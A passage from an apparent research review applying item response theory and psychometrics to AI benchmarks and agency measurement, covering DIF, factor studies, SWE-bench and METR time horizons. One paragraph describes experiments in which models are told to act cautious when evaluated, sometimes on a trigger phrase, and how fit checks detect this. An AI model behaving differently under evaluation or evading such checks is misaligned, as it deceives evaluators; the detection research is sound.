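$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_k S_{1k} F_{2k} / n_k}{\sum_k F_{1k} S_{2k} / n_k}$$

In band $k$, $S_{1k}$ and $F_{1k}$ are the numbers of models in group 1 that pass and fail, $S_{2k}$ and $F_{2k}$ are the same for group 2, and $n_k$ is the total. A ratio near 1 suggests that the item works similarly for both groups. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that logistic regression extends this method by letting the gap between groups vary with ability.

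Suppose 20 models from each of two developers attempt a large-map task, and all 40 are equally persistent. One developer's models have the better memory of the second model in the table, and 16 of them pass. The other developer's models have the poorer memory of the first model in the table, and 11 pass. The odds ratio is 3.3, which is a large difference, but chance would produce a gap of this size more than one time in ten. Reliably detecting a difference this large on a single task would take about 56 models from each developer. Stewart and colleagues had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and they note that models from the same developer are not independent test-takers because they share training pipelines. Testing all the large-map tasks as a bundle, which Wallin and Huang describe as an option in some methods, would help with the small number of models but would not make them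 independent.

### Why DIF tests need items known to be fair

To match models on ability, an evaluator needs some items that are known to be invariant. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, on which one group's log-odds of passing exceed the other's by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 at equal ability. If an evaluator wrongly assumes that the fifth item is the invariant one, they will estimate the differences as −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and overestimate the first group's average ability by 0.8. The three invariant items will then look biased, and the evaluator can't detect the error from the responses, because the correct and mistaken estimates predict the same passes and failures.

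One remedy is to assume that most items are fair and treat the median difference as zero, which gives the right answer here. But that assumption may not hold for a harder edition. If the differences were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, and the two fair items would appear biased.

In the extreme case, every item favours one group in proportion to the item's discrimination. Wallin and Huang show that no DIF and a higher average ability for that group would then explain the data equally well. If a harder edition consists entirely of large-map tasks that demand memory in this way, the DIF test will not detect the problem. The evaluator therefore has to keep some tasks that demand little memory but are still hard enough to measure persistence. Nearly every model passes a saturated small-map task, so matching models by their scores on such tasks hardly ensures that they are equally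 persistent.

### What counts as a group of AI models

When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, 13 of HarmBench's 398 usable items still showed differential item functioning (DIF). Only one item did when they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text. The overall score had probably hidden differences between these kinds of refusal. However, Stewart and colleagues caution that they estimated the narrower abilities from the same items they were testing for DIF, so matching on those estimates may also have hidden real differences between the developers.

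Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, compared five families of open models, including Qwen and Llama, on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They rescored the models using the half of each benchmark with the least DIF, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. Overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places. When the models were rescored on random halves with the same mix, only 11% to 25% of such pairs did. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and a review of the high-DIF questions found no type of content that explained the differences. The benchmarks did not test agency, but the result matters for any saturated test, because the leading models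 are often less than a point apart.

Model generation is the most important grouping for a harder edition, since evaluators want to compare new models with old ones. It is also difficult to use, because if every new model outscores every old one, no ability band contains both for the evaluator to compare.

Evaluators might also compare models that reason at length before answering with models that answer directly. If one model can do both, turning reasoning on changes its overall performance, which makes matching on ability hard to define. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) raises the same problem for versions of a benchmark in different languages.

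A flagged item still needs an explanation, because DIF shows an association between group and performance, not a cause (*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, 2026). Detecting DIF requires each model's result on each task, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that publishing such data should become the default.

### Four further checks

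Besides invariance, an evaluator can check a test's dimensionality, meaning the number of separate traits needed to predict which models pass which tasks. Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench needs more than one. But a test can have a single dimension and still measure the wrong trait. If all models are equally persistent, their scores on the large map differ only because of memory, so a single dimension fits the scores perfectly. Traits that rise together also look like a single trait. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard factor models of benchmark results produced a dominant factor that appeared to stand in for model size. If larger models are both more persistent and better at remembering, a factor analysis may be unable to separate the two traits.

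Changing a task's form while keeping its difficulty constant can expose other irrelevant influences. The evaluator could change the map from a castle to an office building of the same size, or reword the instructions. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems changed scores drastically. Jo and Wilson point out that benchmarks usually contain only one phrasing of each question. Averaging scores over several phrasings gives a better estimate of capability if the effects of natural phrasings cancel out. This check would not reveal the influence of memory in the map example, because navigating the office would take as much memory as navigating the castle, and the pass rates would stay at 57% and 81%.

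Measuring memory separately reveals the problem. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such subsidiary skills alone and adjusting scores for them, and the goal-directedness measure of Everitt and colleagues similarly compares a model's results with its component skills. Dividing each model's large-map pass rate by its memory score gives a persistence estimate of about 0.95 for both models (0.57/0.60 and 0.81/0.85). This correction is imprecise, since if each rate for the first model comes from 50 trials, its persistence estimate has a standard error of about 0.16. The correction also depends on having identified every relevant skill and on the skills combining as assumed. If a model gives up early on the memory test, the evaluator will underestimate its memory and wrongly attribute its failures on the map to poor memory.

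The remaining check is whether scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as how often an agent finishes real projects. Successful prediction is strong evidence that a test is useful, but Messick notes that an irrelevant skill can improve prediction when the outcome also requires it. Large-map scores might predict success on large software projects well because both depend on memory. Messick therefore also asks for discriminant evidence, which shows that a score is distinct from measures of other traits. If large-map scores rise and fall with scores on a pure memory test, the large maps are probably not measuring persistence.

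### Whether difficulty is part of agency

The map example assumes that memory is not part of what the test is meant to measure. One could object that agency includes sustained work on hard problems, and that an agent that loses track of a large map is therefore less of an agent. On this view, removing the demand for memory makes the test easier to interpret but leaves out some of what it should measure.

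Messick's account supports part of this objection. He observes that skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader construct that includes both. Agency is often defined as a broad construct. Bean and colleagues found that 61% of the definitions in their review described a composite, an ability that combines several others, and they give agentic capabilities as an example. They recommend measuring each part of a composite separately. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab says that how to define constructs for AI is unresolved, and warns that without a definition, validity analysis has nothing to assess a test against.

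The right definition of agency depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A company deciding how much work to delegate cares whether the agent finishes, so memory is part of what the test should measure. A safety researcher asking whether a model will keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles needs to measure persistence separately from memory, because a test that mixes the two could make the model look more or less persistent than it is. Test builders should decide which kinds of difficulty are part of agency before they see the scores. Otherwise they can count any gap in scores as a difference in agency.

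A stronger version of the objection is that persistence may not stay at 0.95 on the large map. A model that rarely gives up on easy searches may give up often on long, frustrating ones, which only a hard task would reveal. The first model's 57% could come from a persistence of 0.60 and a memory of 0.95 instead of the reverse. An evaluator could find out by giving the model an automatic log of every place it has searched, which would raise its effective memory to, say, 0.99. Its pass rate should then rise to about 94% if memory was the problem, but stay near 59% if the model was giving up.

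## Statistical studies of many models' item-by-item results

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built an unusually large table of item-by-item results for AI safety. They tested up to 192 chat models on 5,255 items from eight benchmarks and recorded one answer per model per item. Most of the items are harmful requests that a model should refuse. Others are harmless requests that look harmful, or questions that test truthfulness. No item requires a model to pursue a goal through a sequence of actions, so the study provides evidence about what IRT can do but no direct evidence about agency.

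### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each of the eight benchmarks separately, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every item to look for a few underlying traits that could produce the correlations between the eight estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

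They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, measure refusal strictness, and models' abilities on them correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, the set of harmless requests that look harmful, measures the same factor in reverse. Its correlations with the other two sets are between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones.

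The exact number of factors is uncertain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all the items together, two factors gave the best score on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Predictions for models left out of the fit improved greatly with a second factor, less with a third and only slightly with a fourth. The researchers treat the existence of at least two abilities as the robust finding.

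An average is hard to interpret when its benchmarks reward opposite behavior. A model that starts refusing more requests scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so its average may barely change. Using 25 adaptively chosen items, the researchers reproduced the ranking of models on this three-benchmark average with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, the correlation rose to 0.96. A suite of agency tests would have the same problem if it rewarded both persisting with a task and readily stopping when asked.

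Fitting one ability per benchmark also assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait. HarmBench measures more than one, partly because it includes requests for copyrighted text. Even after Stewart and colleagues removed those requests, two dimensions predicted unseen results better than one. They also wanted to examine three other datasets from the same safety suite, but models passed 92% to 94% of those items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. Saturation therefore also removes the data evaluators need to find out what a test measures.

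The study's adaptive tests needed only about ten items to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which have 296, 438 and 1,318 usable items. The errors were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the model rankings correlated with the full benchmarks' rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. But at 50 items, random selection recovered scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

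A fitted IRT model can also reveal suspicious results, because it gives the probability of each pattern of passes and failures. Failing easy items while passing hard ones is improbable at any ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction covered only one category of harm, and in others it applied only when a trigger phrase appeared. Checking for improbable patterns caught 90% of the first kind of run and 97% of the second, but also flagged 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious throughout, because those models just looked stricter. Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of them. The models were following instructions, and a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

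### Why estimates from few models are unstable

With few models, chance alone can make an item's estimated discrimination infinite. Suppose four models with abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 attempt an item of difficulty 0, and only the two stronger ones pass. The probability of this result is 26% if the item's discrimination is 1, 65% if it is 3, and 99% if it is 10. Because the probability keeps rising with discrimination, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, even though an item with ordinary discrimination would produce the same result about a quarter of the time.

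With a normal prior on the logarithm of the discrimination (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5), the estimate in this example falls to about 1.3, which mostly reflects the prior.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much this matters by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. Without priors, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Items rank highly partly by chance, and an adaptive test selects the items that rank highly. Since information grows with the square of discrimination, an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination provides only 8% of the expected information about a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty.

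### Predicting an agent's full score from a tenth of the tasks

Tables of agent results have even fewer test-takers, because each run is expensive. Many come from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent must resolve a real issue in a software project, and the project's tests check its code. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied four versions with between 300 and 2,294 tasks each. It used results from 70 agents on one version, 35 on another, and only 14 on each of the other two. It aimed to predict a new agent's score on all the tasks by running it on 10% of them.

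They use the four-parameter IRT model and interpret the upper limit $d$ as a feasibility ceiling. For example, if a task's hidden tests require a function name that the instructions never mention, even an excellent agent will often fail. They also summarise transcripts of earlier agents' attempts with a language model, and use the summaries to adjust the estimates of each task's difficulty and discrimination during training.

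Duan and colleagues divide the tasks into bands by past pass rate and choose the most informative ones within each band, because choosing the most informative tasks overall tended to produce a set of very hard, similar tasks. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of agents in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.888 means that about 94% of pairs are in the right order.

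| Method, using 10% of tasks | Average error in full score | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 4.1 points | 0.888 |
| No transcript summaries when choosing tasks | 5.4 points | 0.860 |
| No transcript summaries when training the ability estimator | 6.8 points | 0.773 |
| Tasks chosen for information alone | 17.6 points | 0.825 |

Choosing tasks for information alone harmed the predicted scores much more than the rankings. Hard tasks can show which of two agents is stronger, but they give little evidence about how many easier tasks each would pass. A test builder therefore needs to decide whether a shortened test is for ranking agents or predicting their scores.

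The complete method was clearly better at predicting scores than seven earlier ones, the best of which had an average error of 12.6 points. Its advantage in ranking agents is less certain. On the full SWE-bench, its reported $\tau$ of 0.956 means it misordered two of the 91 possible pairs of the fourteen agents, while the best earlier methods misordered three. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder edition, it misordered five pairs and the best earlier methods misordered six.

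The estimates for individual tasks are also fragile, because each task on those two benchmarks had only 10 or 11 training results from which to estimate four parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about 170 models per benchmark and still found that the four-parameter model was never worth its extra complexity. Duan and colleagues tested how well their method predicts scores, but good predictions do not prove that a task with a low estimated ceiling is infeasible.

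### Separating the model from its scaffold

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each part its own ability:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - b$$

Leaderboards rarely include the same combinations of model and scaffold, but they often share one or the other. Ge and colleagues used these overlaps to combine results from four coding benchmarks. They also predicted results on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks human reviewers have checked, for models and scaffolds that did not appear together in the data used for fitting. Given one success and one failure, their method assigned the success a higher probability 93% of the time, compared with 85% when using each task's average pass rate.

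Their method was much less reliable for a benchmark on which no agent had yet run, where it had to predict task difficulty from the instructions, the code and the reference solution. On SWE-bench Pro, it ranked successes above failures at most 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model fitted to the actual results. Test builders can use such predictions as a rough guide when they write a harder edition, but they still have to run agents on it to learn how hard it is.

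Adding separate abilities for the model and the scaffold assumes that a better scaffold helps every model by the same amount in log-odds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found evidence against this in public results from SWE-bench Verified. Of two scaffolds, one scored higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o, which a sum of separate abilities cannot reproduce. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds. Teams choose and tune models and scaffolds together, so these differences may partly reflect the teams' effort.

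Rankings seem to hold up better than scores when the scaffold changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compared 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that predictions of absolute scores got worse when the scaffold changed, while predictions of rank order remained stable. Testing agents only on tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70% removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the rankings well. In an agency test, a model's $\theta$ therefore describes the model with a particular scaffold. A scaffold that keeps a list of unfinished steps, for example, may supply some of the persistence that the test attributes to the model.

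### How little separates the leading agents

A benchmark can measure a wide field of agents well and still fail to separate the best. Liu and colleagues analysed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. The ten best agents all solved 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish between any of them. In a two-parameter fit, the benchmark gave 2.3 times as much information about a median agent as about one in the top ten. The tasks that no longer separated the top ten had a higher average discrimination than the rest (2.52 against 1.82) because they had distinguished earlier agents well.

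The benchmark's internal consistency, which measures how much its tasks agree in ranking agents, was 0.994 across all agents but 0.475 among the top ten. No agent in the top thirty differed significantly from the one ranked just below it. The top thirty's scores spanned only 8.8 percentage points, so even the average error of 4.1 points that Duan and colleagues achieved would be too large to rank them.

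Deleting uninformative tasks can widen the spread of scores without making a test better at distinguishing agents. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty agents without the tasks that all or none of the top twenty had solved. The spread of scores more than doubled, to 18.7 points, but still no agent differed significantly from its neighbour in the ranking. When two agents take the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ provide evidence about which is better, and the deletion adds none of those.

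Adding more tasks of the same kind would separate the agents very slowly, because they succeed on largely the same tasks. Among the leading agents, the stronger of two typically solved about 94% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of agents with adjacent ranks would take about 26,000 such tasks. About 900 would be enough if the two agents' results differed on 11% of the tasks and the stronger agent solved 60% of those. They recommend judging new tasks by whether the agents' results differ on them and whether those differences favour one agent.

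Some agent benchmarks still have measurable headroom. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits a one-parameter model to results on 250 software-security tasks, with four attempts per agent at each task. It estimates that 66 tasks have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78. This count directly estimates how many tasks are left to distinguish stronger agents, but it cannot show whether those tasks are hard for reasons related to agency.

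### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models from many years on one scale, even though no benchmark is suitable for all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which the research group Epoch AI uses to keep the index up to date. It resembles the two-parameter model but treats a whole benchmark as one item and predicts a score instead of a pass:

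$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability.

Two benchmarks can be put on the same scale if some models have been tested on both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model that scores 73% on the easier benchmark has a capability of 1, and a middle model that scores 88% has a capability of 2. The middle model also scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 3. A new model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark has a capability of 4. The new model is therefore 3 units above the old one, although no benchmark was used to test both.

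In practice the slopes are unknown too, and a single shared model cannot determine them. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them and such scores barely constrain the estimate.

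The index assumes that one number describes a model's capability, and its errors show where this assumption fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and often worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of almost the same data, in which he found a second dimension that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. He named it "Claudiness".

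A difference in agency could be hidden in the same way. If two models have the same index but one keeps to its goals better on long tasks, the formula can only treat the difference as error. The index predicts METR's time horizons well, explaining about 85% of the variance in their logarithms. (A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it is predicted to complete half the time.) But this could mean either that long tasks mainly measure general capability or that agency and general capability have improved together.

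Using whole benchmarks instead of items has drawbacks too. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the method would in effect count it twice, even though no model's answers had changed. Researchers also can't test for differential item functioning (DIF) with only benchmark averages.

The index can reveal changes in the speed of progress, but not very reliably. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved about 1.95 times as fast after spring 2024 as before. On simulated data with no acceleration, their detection method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

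### Factor and invariance studies of agent benchmarks

Several studies confirm that a single dimension accounts for most differences in scores across general benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which includes tests of economically useful work, the first component explains 79% of the variance. Parallel analysis, a standard check, finds that this is the only component larger than random data of the same size would produce.

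The number of dimensions depends on which benchmarks researchers include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one dimension described models almost completely on four benchmarks, but that adding GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, revealed a second. The effect was small, since the first dimension still explained about 90% of the variance in a sample of 19 models, but it shows that a harder test can measure a difference between models that the old tests did not.

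Evidence about agents is limited. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. The first component explains 49% of the variance, but the typical correlation between benchmarks is only 0.22. When the analysis uses ranks instead of scores, no component passes parallel analysis. The paper therefore does not infer a common safety trait.

*BenchScope* (2026) comes closest to a factor study of an agent benchmark. It analyses the individual tasks of SWE-bench Verified and finds that the first component, which explains 50.5% of the variance, is almost identical to the overall pass rate. The second, which explains 7.3%, separates agents from before 2025 from later ones very accurately. The paper attributes this to a change in how agents navigate a codebase. If that is right, old and new agents with the same overall score may pass different tasks, and the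 benchmark would not be invariant across generations. But the analysis did not match agents on ability. It also used principal components, a method that Kearns notes treats all variation in scores, including measurement error, as shared between items.

No published study appears to have tested an agent benchmark for measurement invariance, or to have used factor analysis to separate agency from general capability. Researchers could start with SWE-bench Verified, whose maintainers publish the result of every submission on every task. They would first have to identify the model and scaffold behind each submission, since only 46% of submissions name a single model in a usable form. To isolate agency, they would also need tasks that require different amounts of persistence or planning but the same level of coding skill.

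## Task suites timed on human experts

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, measures how hard a task is by recording how long paid human experts take to do it, whereas item response theory estimates difficulty from which AI models pass the task. METR uses the experts' times to calculate a model's time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025).

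Test developers can add harder tasks to a saturated test's existing scale once they have timed human experts on them, without needing anchor tasks or models that took both editions. But this works only if expert time predicts a model's success in the same way for long tasks as for short ones.

### From expert times to a horizon

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of METR's longer tasks. The test-taker must write functions that process payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. The shortest tasks in the suite take a few seconds.

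METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation keeps up to date, explains how it gets from such tasks to a horizon:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They try to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent.
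2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task's quality.
3. METR runs the AI model on each task six times and scores each run as a pass or a failure. Reviewers check the runs that look like cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of expert time.
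5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

With task length measured in doublings, the curve is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta \,\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the expert time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope $\beta$ is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability $p$ gives

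$$t_p = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% success horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than 10 hours. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens the horizon from 10 hours to about 2.

| Success rate | Log-odds | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Task length |
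|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 2 hours |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.9 | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 3 minutes |

This curve is close to the two-parameter model of item response theory, with the logarithm of expert time as the difficulty. But the slope varies by AI model instead of by task, so a model's predicted chance of success is the same on every task of the same length.

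A 10-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model in the example still fails a fifth of two-hour tasks, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand over every shorter task.

### How the suite ran out of long tasks

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 took experts eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The table compares the two versions.

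| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's horizon | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Upper end of its 95% interval | 21 hours | 12 hours |
| Doubling time of horizons since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The new long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. They also made progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look faster, because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If expert time captured everything that makes a task hard, replacing some tasks with others would add noise to the horizons but shouldn't systematically raise them for new models and lower them for old ones.

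The extra headroom lasted about a month. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the model's upper limit.

A March 2026 note by METR allows a rough estimate of how often Opus 4.6 would pass the suite's longest tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. The model's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which implies a slope of about 0.4 for the curve relating its success rate to task length. On that curve, it has a 37% chance of passing a 30-hour task. The part of the curve where it would usually fail lies almost entirely beyond the longest task, so METR had to extrapolate that part from results on shorter tasks.

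When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The original curve had to allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks. With a slope of 0.4 and a 12-hour horizon, it predicts that the model fails about 2% of one-minute tasks. With the short-task failures removed, the best-fitting slope is about 0.65, which predicts failure on only 0.25% of one-minute tasks. The steeper curve also falls faster on long tasks, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

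The note tests several other reasonable choices. Different curve shapes change Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduces the 50% horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Most of these choices have smaller effects on weaker models, because the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

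In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

### The November 2026 update

METR next tried to restore headroom with a new suite, TH2, which appeared on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more tasks that are open-ended.

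Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The January suite gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure is in the same range, so it shows no sign of a slowdown. Showing further acceleration would require a comparison using the same tasks and starting date.

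Forecasts based on this trend need even more care. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to results from the January suite, using a Bayesian form of item response theory. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. Doublings of expert time also need not reflect equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every available measure of AI progress has this problem.

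Extending the suite has made the human times less certain. Faisal notes that most of the times in the new suite are estimates. This is because timing experts on long tasks takes so much work. Timing three experts on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, even if every attempt succeeded. In its March note, METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true task length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore take 10 hours or 160. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel over many tasks, but if METR's staff tend to overestimate long tasks, every horizon near the top of the scale will be too high.

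Kinniment and colleagues also model a new capability index, the MCI. An index of this kind can include tasks nobody has timed, but its units are harder to interpret than hours of work. METR has separately proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which AI and human work bring equal improvements.

For the study of agency, the most important new tasks are those that require judgement and give no quick, automatic sign of success. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

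Models are getting better at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated them "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar is apparently lower than the standard METR would require to use a design. These ratings can be ranked but have no units, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. There are also only a few such tasks, and the scores depend on the opinions of METR's own staff.

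An agent debugging a program can run it, read the error message and try again. Designing an evaluation also means pursuing a goal through many steps, but the agent has to judge its own work, perhaps for days, before it gets any feedback. A time horizon measured mostly on tasks like debugging therefore shows how well a model pursues goals when feedback is frequent. Training may widen the gap in performance between the two kinds of task, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Tasks that rely on judgement may also need more expertise, in which case low scores on them would be less informative about agency.

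### Errors in the human times

METR treats the average human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without that assumption. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a reported 10-hour horizon could then be 4 or 23 hours.

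The two results are consistent because of the logarithm. Suppose every recorded time is too short by the same factor $c$. Each model's true horizon is then $c\,h$, and

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

so every point on the chart moves up by the same distance and the slope of the trend stays the same.

The slope of the trend changes if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have assigned stronger experts to harder tasks, which would cause this kind of error, though the available data cannot test it. Suppose the people who attempted 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical experts, those who attempted one-minute tasks were typical, and the error grew steadily in between. A task recorded as 16 hours would then take a typical expert 32. From one minute to 16 hours, horizons would have doubled 10.9 times instead of 9.9, making the true doubling time 9%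 shorter than the reported one. If the entire error arose between one hour and 16 hours, horizons would have doubled five times in that range instead of four, making the doubling time for recent models 20% shorter. The long-run trend is therefore much more reliable than any claim about the past year or two.

Failed human attempts are another source of error, because METR leaves them out when it averages the times. Suppose two experts finish a task in 4 and 5 hours, and a third gives up after 10. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.5 hours. If the third expert would have needed at least 10 hours, the mean for all three is at least 5.8 hours, or 31% more. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, a METR researcher explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and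 agrees that counting the failures would increase the measured times. The researcher adds that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, which would shorten the times.

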